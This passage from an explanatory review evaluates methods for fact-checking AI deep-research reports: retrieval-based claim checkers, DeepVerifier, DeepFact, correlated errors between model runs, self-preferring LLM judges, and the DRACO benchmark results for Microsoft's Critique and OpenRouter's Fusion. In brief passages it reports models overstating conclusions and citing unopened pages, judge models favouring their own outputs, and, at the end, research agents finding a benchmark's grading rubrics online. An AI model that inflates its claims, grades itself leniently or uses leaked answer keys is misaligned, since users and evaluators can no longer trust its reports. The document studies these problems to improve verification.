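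Researchers measured smoothing by having one agent search all the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search them for limits and contradictions. An LLM judge then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning that it was materially overstated. Across four sets of questions, 85–93% of the conclusions from Gemini's deep research scored 3 or more, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search and 23–32% for two GPT-5.6 models with web search. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of a sample of the judge's flags.

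One likely cause is that the systems cite pages they haven't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write their reports again, giving them the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each conclusion to the strength of its evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that were still materially overstated.

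| Model | Web search only | Web search and instructions | Full documents | Full documents and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 26 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 44 | 51 | 25 |

Instructions alone did little to help Luna, which had mostly snippets. Sonnet still overstated half of its conclusions when given the documents without the instructions. When given both, the models usually kept their main point and added the missing conditions. In the Company A report, that would mean keeping the 37% figure and adding that nearly all of it came from an acquisition.

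## Checking claims one by one with new searches

In a check with retrieval, the model searches for or reopens sources to test a claim. Unlike rereading, a new search can bring in facts the writer never saw, such as the 27% in Company A's accounts when the draft relied on a mistaken news article. It can also bring in false information, so the result depends on which claims the system checks, what it searches for and how it judges the pages it finds.

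### Early versions: CRITIC and SAFE

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer questions from memory and then check its answers with Google. For each query, the model received up to 400 characters from the top result. It used this evidence to critique and revise its answer, for up to three rounds. They also ran the same process without search, so ChatGPT had to supply the evidence from memory. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer for each set of 500 questions.

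| Question set | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (questions with several possible readings) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |

Revision raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 percentage points with search and 1.5 without it. These gains were on answers written from memory, whereas a deep-research draft already draws on searches. A more relevant test applied the check to answers that ChatGPT had written using search. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, where the search-based answers had started out less accurate than the ones from memory and so had more room to improve. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell slightly, from 39.1% to 37.9%.

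SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, applied the idea to long texts in 2024. As *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, SAFE splits a text into individual facts and checks each one with a search engine. It grades the text but doesn't correct it.

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) retested SAFE with GPT-4o on three sets of claims that people had labeled true or false. SAFE flagged 60–77% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 10–20% of the true ones. At those rates, in a report with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, SAFE would flag 6 to 8 of the false claims and 9 to 18 of the true ones.

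Xie and colleagues also built their own checker, FIRE, which searches only when the model isn't confident enough to decide from memory. When they turned off search, GPT-4o became worse at identifying false claims in one of the three sets but not in the other two. They think those two sets consisted mostly of common knowledge. Search should matter more for less widely known facts, such as a small company's revenue last year.

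### How DeepVerifier chooses what to check

SAFE checks every fact in a text, which takes many searches and creates many chances for false alarms. A newer system, DeepVerifier, looks for the weakest points in an answer and checks only those. To build it, Wan, Fang and colleagues (*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, 2026) first studied how research agents fail. They ran an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 90 research tasks, and two people compared its failed runs with human solutions.

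The two annotators recorded 555 errors and sorted them into five categories with 13 subcategories. The most common were errors in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or relying on generic searches. Reasoning errors, such as drawing a conclusion too early, were the second most common. The rest involved misunderstanding the task, carrying out an action incorrectly or running out of steps.

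DeepVerifier uses this list of failures to check a new answer in six steps:

1. A model summarizes the log of the agent's run, listing each source and what the agent took from it. The full logs averaged 8.2 million tokens, too many for the model to process at once.
2. The model compares the summary with the list of failures and notes suspicious behavior. For Company A, it might note that the agent took the growth rate from a news article and never opened the accounts.
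3. It writes up to three questions, each tied to a source, such as "Do Company A's 2025 accounts give revenue growth of 37%?"
4. A separate agent searches the web for the answers.
5. A judge model considers the original answer alongside the new evidence and scores it from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). In the retry experiments, a score of 1 or 2 meant rejection.
6. If the judge rejects the answer, the research agent tries again with up to three instructions. These can include the correct answer if the searches found it.

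The prompt for the third step requires yes-or-no questions, although Dhuliawala and colleagues had better results with open questions in Chain-of-Verification. The wording probably matters less here because the agent looks up the answer in a named source.

### What happens when a part is missing

Wan and colleagues compared DeepVerifier with two simpler versions. In one, the judge could not search and had only the agent's log to go on. In the other, the judge could search but was told to verify the whole answer instead of answering narrow questions. All three judged the same answers to web-research questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions with short, known answers.

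The researchers measured precision, the share of rejected answers that really were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected. Recall is the same as the detection rate. F1 combines the two:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A checker that rejects one obviously wrong answer and accepts everything else has perfect precision, but its F1 may be close to zero. The counts in the table come from the reported percentages, which correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones.

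| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 75.0% | 71.4% | 73.2% | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Search without narrow questions | 87.0% | 47.6% | 61.5% | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |
| Judge without search | 100% | 14.3% | 25.0% | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |

The judge without search caught obvious mistakes, such as a failed action, but accepted many answers that rested on secondary sources or made-up facts. The version without narrow questions tended to solve the whole task again and repeat the original agent's reasoning errors. Wan and colleagues describe DeepVerifier's advantage as a 12–48% improvement in F1, but these figures are the percentage-point differences between its score of 73.2 and the two lower scores.

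The ranking depends on how many answers are wrong, which was nearly half in this test. Suppose that 90 claims are right and 10 are wrong, and that each version rejects right and wrong claims at the same rates as in the test. DeepVerifier would reject about seven wrong claims and 19 right ones, while the version without narrow questions would reject about five wrong claims and six right ones. DeepVerifier would still find more errors, but most of its rejections would be mistaken. For a good draft, the better choice would depend on whether rejected claims are checked against the evidence again or rewritten immediately.

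### How many retries help

On the full set of 165 GAIA questions, retrying rejected answers raised the agent's accuracy from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% after four rounds of feedback. Accuracy then fell to about 59% by the tenth round. The gain was larger on the web-research questions, where accuracy rose from about 52% to a peak of 63.5%. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on the full set rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%.

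Two other tests peaked sooner. On XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search benchmark, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% after two retries but fell to 44% after ten. On BrowseComp, which asks for information that is very hard to find, it rose from 5% to 10% after two retries and ended at 9%. Early retries fixed many wrong answers, which soon left fewer that the system could fix. Meanwhile, the checker kept rejecting some right answers, which the agent then replaced with wrong ones. Two to four retries were enough in these tests, and further ones mostly just used more compute.

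Gains on short answers may not carry over to reports. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, Bai, Bing and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of verification to a research agent. During the search, the agent gathers feedback and explores alternatives instead of just following its first guess. At the end, the system reviews the whole chain of evidence and, if it is too weak, has the agent continue or try again.

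With both, the score on BrowseComp rose from 74.0% to 88.2%. But when Bai and colleagues tested the agents on 50 requests for long reports, the factuality score rose only from 78.5 to 79.1, a difference that could easily be chance. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that BrowseComp requires a single answer, so the system can concentrate its checking on that answer. A report contains many claims, and evidence for its main conclusion may not verify other details, such as a growth rate.

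### Experts and automated checkers on real reports

*DeepFact* tests claim-by-claim checking on deep-research reports from OpenAI, Gemini and an open-source system. Huang and colleagues asked whether the wider research literature supported each claim, regardless of the source the report cited. This comes closer to testing whether a claim is true than a citation check does. A claim failed if a reliable source contradicted it or if the evidence was inconclusive.

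Of the test-set claims that the researchers hadn't altered to test the checkers, 27% failed. The researchers chose claims that were important or likely to be wrong, so this isn't an error rate for whole reports.

The PhD-level specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly, even though they were working in their own fields and their pay depended partly on passing that test. The researchers had made 120 of the 143 claims false, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the false ones.

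The specialists did much better when they could review an automated checker's verdict and evidence. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9% over three rounds with increasingly capable checkers. They didn't simply defer to the checker, since they switched to its verdict 80% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, but only 17% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same claims repeatedly. Even so, the results suggest that judging an argument about a claim is easier than researching the claim from scratch.

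The best of these checkers was DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built for the study. It reads the whole report to understand what a claim means, runs several broad searches and summarizes the documents it finds. It then asks detailed questions about each document, because a summary may omit a condition or number needed to judge the claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more before giving a verdict.

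The table compares it with SAFE and with GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that the team adapted for checking. All ran on GPT-4.1 except in the last row. The detection rates are approximate because they are calculated from the other reported scores.

| Checker | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | About 80% | 59.4% | Negligible |
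| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | About 22% | 1.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | About 56% | 11.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | About 75% | 11.8% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | About 80% | 8.1% | Not reported |

SAFE had a much higher false-alarm rate here than in Xie and colleagues' tests. It relies on search snippets, which often don't contain the evidence for a technical claim, and it tends to reject a claim when it finds no match. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake and accepted pages only loosely related to the claim. At the rates for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, a check of 90 good claims and 10 bad ones would flag about eight of the bad claims and seven of the good ones. That list would be useful for a person to review, but automatically rewriting every flagged claim could easily do harm.

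These scores probably favor DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists read DeepFact-Eval's arguments before revising the labels the researchers used to grade it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune a benchmark to a checker's style.

Results on older benchmarks are mixed. DeepFact-Eval matched the existing labels for 84.6% of claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, but only 55% in ExpertQA, which contains model answers to experts' questions. After reviewing the SciFact mismatches, the researchers concluded that many of the original labels were wrong and estimated the checker's true accuracy at 94.7%. They didn't review the claims where the checker matched the labels, so they could have missed errors common to both.

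### Checking during training and drafting

Developers can also train a model to check claims itself. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the AI company StepFun, describes a team of agents that produced training examples for this. The *extract* agent broke a passage into points to verify, such as dates, figures and causes. The *plan* agent decided which points to check and what kind of source would settle them, and the *verify* agent searched several sources. A *replan* agent revised the plan as results came in. The *report* agent marked each point as supported, refuted or doubtful and attached the evidence.

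A judge model kept only the examples in which the verdict followed from the evidence. StepFun then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these and many other examples. The finished product is a single agent that may have learned to check claims in this way, but no separate team of agents verifies each report.

StepFun's main results measure general quality. The model met 61.42% of the criteria in ResearchRubrics, which cover reasoning and clarity as well as factual accuracy. It also did well on an Elo rating based on which of two reports experts preferred. Neither result shows how many factual errors the verification training removed, since the model was also trained in planning, searching and writing.

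In *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, Google researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built searching into the revision of a draft. The model writes a first draft mostly from memory. The system then uses the draft to choose a search question, finds an answer and revises the draft, for up to 20 rounds. A final agent writes the report from all the answers and revisions. The system is named after diffusion models, which create an image by removing random noise step by step. Here the "noise" is whatever is vague, missing or wrong in the first draft.

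Each revision can add details or verify existing ones, but the system chooses its questions to fill gaps in the draft. It can easily notice that a growth rate for Company A is missing, but it may not see a gap where the draft confidently states an invented rate of 37%. The method gives the system many chances to find such an error but doesn't ensure that it checks every number.

Han and colleagues measured the general quality of full reports by their helpfulness and comprehensiveness. Accuracy was one of four parts of helpfulness, along with qualities such as fluency. An LLM judge preferred the system's reports to those from OpenAI's deep research 69.1% of the time on one set of requests and 74.5% on another.

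Han and colleagues measured correctness separately only on questions with short answers. The base agent and the two additions produced these percentages of correct answers:

| Version | Humanity's Last Exam, questions needing search | Humanity's Last Exam, full text-only set | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base research agent | 26.8 | 28.6 | 61.8 |
| With several versions of each step, graded and merged | 30.6 | 29.4 | 63.0 |
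| With draft revision through search as well | 33.9 | 34.3 | 69.1 |

Revising the draft through search added 3.3 to 6.1 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the method improves answers, although the experiment can't separate the effect of correcting old claims from the effect of finding new information. Han and Lee (2025) write in a Google Research post, also titled *Deep researcher with test-time diffusion*, that a product version is available in Google Agentspace, a service for businesses. They don't mention the Gemini app.

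### What searches cost and where they fail

Thorough checks are expensive. For each claim, DeepFact-Eval used the equivalent of about 517,000 input tokens of GPT-4.1, roughly twice what Google estimates for a full typical run of its standard research agent. At December 2025 prices, checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $232. Checking the claims in groups of ten would cut this to about $42 but lower accuracy. SAFE cost less than two cents per claim with GPT-4o in Xie and colleagues' tests, but it did poorly on research reports.

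More searching doesn't always improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-Researcher a larger search budget, its cost per claim rose from $0.18 to $0.28 and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Xie and colleagues found that forcing FIRE to search at least twice roughly doubled its search costs and made its verdicts slightly worse, possibly because irrelevant results misled the model. MiroThinker's accuracy on BrowseComp rose with a larger computing budget, but only from 85.9% to 88.2% when the budget quadrupled.

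Some claims have no source that the system can open. For example, a company's accounts may be behind a paywall or unpublished. In *CompareDR*, Wu and colleagues tell their fact-checking model not to count a claim as a factual error just because it can't obtain a source. The model must return "insufficient material" instead, and it can't use its own memory or a search snippet as proof.

A system that revises reports also needs to distinguish claims it couldn't confirm from claims it found to be false. If it deletes every unconfirmed claim, it will remove true claims about obscure subjects, but if it keeps them all without comment, it will leave made-up figures in the report. It can avoid both mistakes by stating that it found no source to confirm the claim.

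Finding a source can also create false confidence. Xie and colleagues examined 135 claims that their checker had apparently judged wrongly and traced 30 of them to missing, incomplete or incorrect external evidence. In one case, a page gave the number of mammal species in the Amazon as more than 430, but the correct number was 427. The problem is worse when search results include misleading documents, as in the experiments in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026).

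Pages that copy one another add no independent evidence, so a checker that counts them as separate sources will treat a wrong number as better supported than it is. To avoid this, the checker has to trace each page's figure to its source. For Company A, it can also leave the 37% out of the query and search for the accounts directly.

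## Comparing separate runs and using a second model as reviewer

Comparing separate runs and having a second model review the draft are attractive ways to check claims that are hard to look up, because neither requires finding a page that confirms or refutes the claim.

The argument for comparing runs has three premises:

1. Separate attempts make different errors.
2. Disagreement therefore reveals errors, and agreement is a sign that the answer is right.
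3. When attempts disagree, the system can tell which answer to keep.

The argument for using two different models is that they should share fewer errors than two runs of the same model.

### Three runs that are each right 80% of the time

Suppose three runs answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Company A's revenue grew by more than 30%. Each run is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning a mistake in one run doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

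If the runs always get the same questions wrong, perhaps because they all read the same mistaken article, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so voting adds nothing. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which half of each run's errors have a cause that all three runs share.

| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Answer is right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
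| Half shared | 86.9% | 73.3% | 86.2% |
| All shared | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

The last column matters most to someone comparing reports. When runs disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. But agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the runs' errors are mostly independent. If half of the errors are shared, three matching answers are right about 86% of the time, which is not much better than a single run.

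Comparing runs works slightly better for exact figures than for yes-or-no questions, because two made-up growth rates are unlikely to match by chance. If three runs all report 37%, the number probably came from a source, though that source may be wrong.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

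Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for comparing the leading products, the ones most people would choose.

When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

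Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the 15 models averaged only about 75%, so a person who picked one at random would have done better with the vote. If the models' errors had been independent and each model had been right 75% of the time, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time, far more often than it was.

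Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The three models were far from independent, but the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain because the human range comes from other research and any group of forecasters will err together when an event surprises everyone.

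These tests mostly measure what models learned in training. Search could make research runs differ more if it leads them to different pages, or less if every run opens the same top-ranked article.

### One success in eight attempts

Google has used results from repeated attempts to argue for more computing. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, compared pass@1 and pass@8 on 200 questions from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark of multi-step research tasks. Pass@1 is the share of questions the agent answers correctly in one attempt, and pass@8 is the share it answers correctly in at least one of eight attempts.

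They present the comparison as evidence for exploring "multiple parallel trajectories for answer verification". But pass@8 doesn't measure verification, because an answer key identifies the successful attempt, as in the early self-correction experiments. Random guessing on questions with five options has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%. Pass@8 is the score a system would get if it always picked a correct answer when at least one of the eight was correct. A real system's score depends on how well it picks.

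For 98.4% of the questions on the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a perfect selector would have scored 98.4%. Majority voting, which anyone can use, scored 84.3%.

A user gets one report and needs it to be right, so their concern is usually the opposite of the one pass@8 addresses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

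The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The table compares it with two easier scores for some of the models.

| Model | One attempt is right | At least one of four attempts is right | All 16 attempts in a group are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
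| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. Small error rates add up over many attempts, so a good answer to one question is weak evidence that the next will be good. In a report with 200 claims, a 2% error rate means about four wrong claims.

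The middle column shows that separate attempts often fail on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one attempt, and four attempts at the same question raised the chance of at least one right answer by only 0.1 points. When it got a question wrong once, it almost always got it wrong again. GPT-6 Luna's errors varied more, but four attempts included a right answer only 85.4% of the time, compared with the 99.6% expected if its errors were independent. Rerunning a strong model is therefore a poor way to expose its remaining mistakes on questions like these.

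Changing the question had more effect. In most groups where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. This suggests that rephrasing a question is a better way to get a second opinion than resubmitting the same prompt, though the evidence is limited because the similar questions often had different details and answers.

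Different models also failed on the same questions. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The models gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The error rates are therefore a poor measure of how often research reports are wrong. The finding that errors recur is more likely to apply to reports, since a model that misreads a table once may well misread it again.

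### Self-preference

A second model might still review a report better than the model that wrote it, if the writer rates its own work too highly. Researchers call this tendency self-preference, and it varies a lot between models. *UDA* (2025) reports that, relative to other judges, some models underrated their own answers by as much as 38% on one benchmark, while others overrated theirs by up to 90%.

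Ratings of whole answers can depend on taste, so a model might prefer its own style for legitimate reasons. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Twelve models judged whether their own and other models' outputs met each criterion, and the researchers counted how often a judge passed an output that had failed.

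Most of the judges passed their own failing work more often than that of unrelated models. GPT-5 showed the largest gap. It was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as an unrelated model's, even though 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. Some of this effect probably comes from judges missing the same errors they made in the original work, rather than from favoritism, but either explanation is a reason to choose an unrelated model as the reviewer.

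On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy, so it may be less of a problem for fact-checking. Some models, including Llama 4 Maverick, graded their own answers more harshly. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of judges from five model families, self-preference fell but didn't disappear.

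A second model used as a judge can make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. Using a reviewer from another company should avoid some of these errors, but the reviewer will still approve any error that both models share.

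### Reviews by the same model and by another

The simplest way to make a review more independent is to start a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. The reviewer was the same kind of model that had written the work. A review in a fresh session, where the model saw only the finished work, had an F1 of 28.6%. A first review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse, but a second review in that session scored 21.7%. The clearest lesson is to avoid repeated reviews in the same conversation.

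A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), used the same material, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and added reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than a fresh review by Claude. But the two models found partly different errors, and one review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude.

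The gain from adding a second model may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one, because one review from each model did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Capability clearly mattered, since the small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Song counted only whether reviewers found errors. The planted errors may differ from the ones models make. Song also had to exclude one set of Claude's reviews because their source could not be confirmed from the records.

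In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 competition problems, then review its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer could read the problem and the draft but couldn't run the program. It returned either the original or a corrected version, which the researchers tested.

| Writer | Reviewer | Right before review | Right after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
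|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 got most of the improvement by reviewing its own drafts, which raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 18.1 when Claude reviewed them. Claude was also better at programming on these problems, so the remaining difference could come from its skill rather than from the use of a different model.

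In the other direction, when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of the 10 wrong programs but broke 13 of the 106 right ones. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if fewer than about 71% of the drafts are correct to begin with, and 91.4% of Claude's were. The 71% figure is a rough estimate because there were only ten wrong programs to fix.

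The best arrangement in this test was to have Claude write the program without a review, which cost $0.23 per problem and was right 91.4% of the time. Having GPT-5.5 write and Claude review cost $0.44 per problem and was right 89.7% of the time. It therefore makes sense to test a stronger model as the writer before adding it to a research system as a reviewer.

### The DRACO benchmark

Microsoft's Critique feature, in which a second model revises the draft of its Researcher agent, is the most prominent use of this idea in a deep-research product. Microsoft tested it on the DRACO benchmark (Deep Research Accuracy, Completeness, and Objectivity). Perplexity, which makes its own deep-research product, led the work on the benchmark.

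*DRACO* (2026) describes 100 tasks in ten areas, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. The tasks began as real requests to Perplexity's deep-research mode, chosen partly because users had been unhappy with an answer. A language model removed personal information and made the requests more specific. Experts then wrote a rubric for each task, averaging 39 criteria. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover breadth and depth, presentation, and citations.

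An LLM judge marks each weighted criterion as met or unmet. The score is the total weight of the met criteria divided by the total of all positive weights, on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, if a rubric's positive weights add up to 100, a report that meets criteria with a total weight of 60 but also makes an error with a weight of −10 scores 50.

Absolute DRACO scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. Perplexity's best version scored 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4 with GPT-5.2, although the order of the leading systems stayed the same. A DRACO score is therefore not the percentage of a report's claims that are true.

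The factual criteria also mostly reward including correct facts rather than avoiding errors. Of the 20.5 factual criteria in an average task, 20.1 list something the report must state correctly, and only 0.4 penalize a false statement. A report therefore usually loses no points for an invented growth rate that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate.

### Microsoft's test of Critique

Microsoft ran Researcher with and without Critique on all 100 tasks and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. gauravanand reports these gains, in points on the 100-point scale:

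| Quality | Gain with Critique | Average number of criteria per task |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 | 8.6 |
| Presentation | 3.04 | 5.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 | 20.5 |

These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, since Microsoft reports p < 0.0001 for each. But the improvement in factual accuracy is small. If the criteria had equal weights, 2.58 points would mean meeting about one more factual criterion in every two reports.

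gauravanand interprets the accuracy gain as a sign that Critique is "challenging weak claims". That may be so, but DRACO can't distinguish it from a reviewer that adds correct facts the draft left out. Because breadth improved more than accuracy, additions probably account for at least part of the gain. In the Company A report, a reviewer could raise the score by mentioning the acquisition while leaving a wrong profit figure in place.

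Critique significantly improved scores in eight of the ten subject areas. The exceptions were academic questions (p = 0.27) and "needle in a haystack" questions (p = 0.16), which depend on finding a specific piece of information. Both areas had widely varying scores and only some of the 100 tasks, so Critique may have helped there even though the test didn't establish a benefit.

Microsoft averaged five runs for each question. In the original DRACO tests, five runs meant that the judge graded the same report five times. Microsoft says it followed the same procedure but doesn't specify whether Researcher wrote one report per question or five. If it wrote only one, averaging reduces variation in grading but not variation between reports.

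The 13.88% figure that Microsoft emphasizes compares Researcher with Critique against Perplexity's deep research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Researcher scored 7.0 points higher, which is about 13.9% of Perplexity's 50.4. The two products differ in their search tools, instructions and models, so the comparison can't show how much the reviewer contributed. Since Critique added only about three points in each area in the table, Researcher was probably ahead of Perplexity before Microsoft added a reviewer.

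Even the comparison with single-model Researcher doesn't show what caused the gain, because Critique adds computing, a second look at the draft and a different model all at once. To separate these effects, Microsoft could test one version in which the original model reviews its own draft in a fresh session, and another that uses the same extra computing for more searches. If self-review also raised factual accuracy by about 2.6 points, the second model would not be the reason for the gain.

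The choice of judge adds some doubt. The judge, GPT-5.2, is an OpenAI model, and Critique uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pombal and colleagues found that judges can favor models from their own family, so GPT-5.2 might score a report slightly higher because an OpenAI model had revised it. Microsoft could check for this by repeating the test with the two other judges used in the DRACO paper.

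No outside group appears to have published a test of Critique. *Dual‑Model Researcher*, an analyst's review (Berry, 2026), says the multi-model features may make first drafts more reliable but that people still need to validate the sources. This advice is sensible, but it is a professional judgment rather than a measured result.

### A second run of the same model

OpenRouter, which offers access to models from many developers, ran a test that comes closer to separating the effect of using a different model from the effect of doing extra work. Its Fusion feature has several models research the same question with web search. A judge lists where their answers agree, contradict each other or leave gaps, and a model then writes a final answer from that analysis. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas reports results on DRACO, including those for a panel of two runs of the same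 model.

| Models that did the research | DRACO score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, run twice | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for all three panels. Running it twice and combining the results raised its score by 6.7 points. Replacing one of those runs with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1 points. So a second run of the same model was enough to produce about three-quarters of the two-model panel's gain. GPT-5.5 was also slightly better on its own, which could explain part of the remaining 2.1 points.

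This is consistent with the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra repeated its mistakes. Two research runs can find different pages through different searches, and a combined report can include facts from both. Those additional facts earn credit on DRACO, so combining two runs could improve the score a great deal while leaving their shared errors in the report.

The scores come from OpenRouter, which sells the feature, and they measure overall quality rather than factual accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, so the scores aren't comparable with Microsoft's. They also depend on the setup. In May, *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) described an earlier test in which Kimi K2.6 scored 27.3 alone. It scored 53.7 in the later test, which used a different set of tools. Given a change that large, a 2.1-point difference between panels may not hold under another setup.

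Adding models didn't always help. In the May test, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed the overall score, which went from 66.0 to 65.9. Scores rose by 2.4 points on academic questions but fell by 2.7 on general knowledge. Gemini alone had scored only 43.5, and Thomas suggests that one model can hold back the others.

OpenRouter also discovered that models' searches were turning up DRACO's grading rubrics online. Thomas attributes this to ordinary search terms rather than deliberate cheating, but the rubrics still reveal which facts earn points. OpenRouter blocked the sites hosting them before producing the later results.

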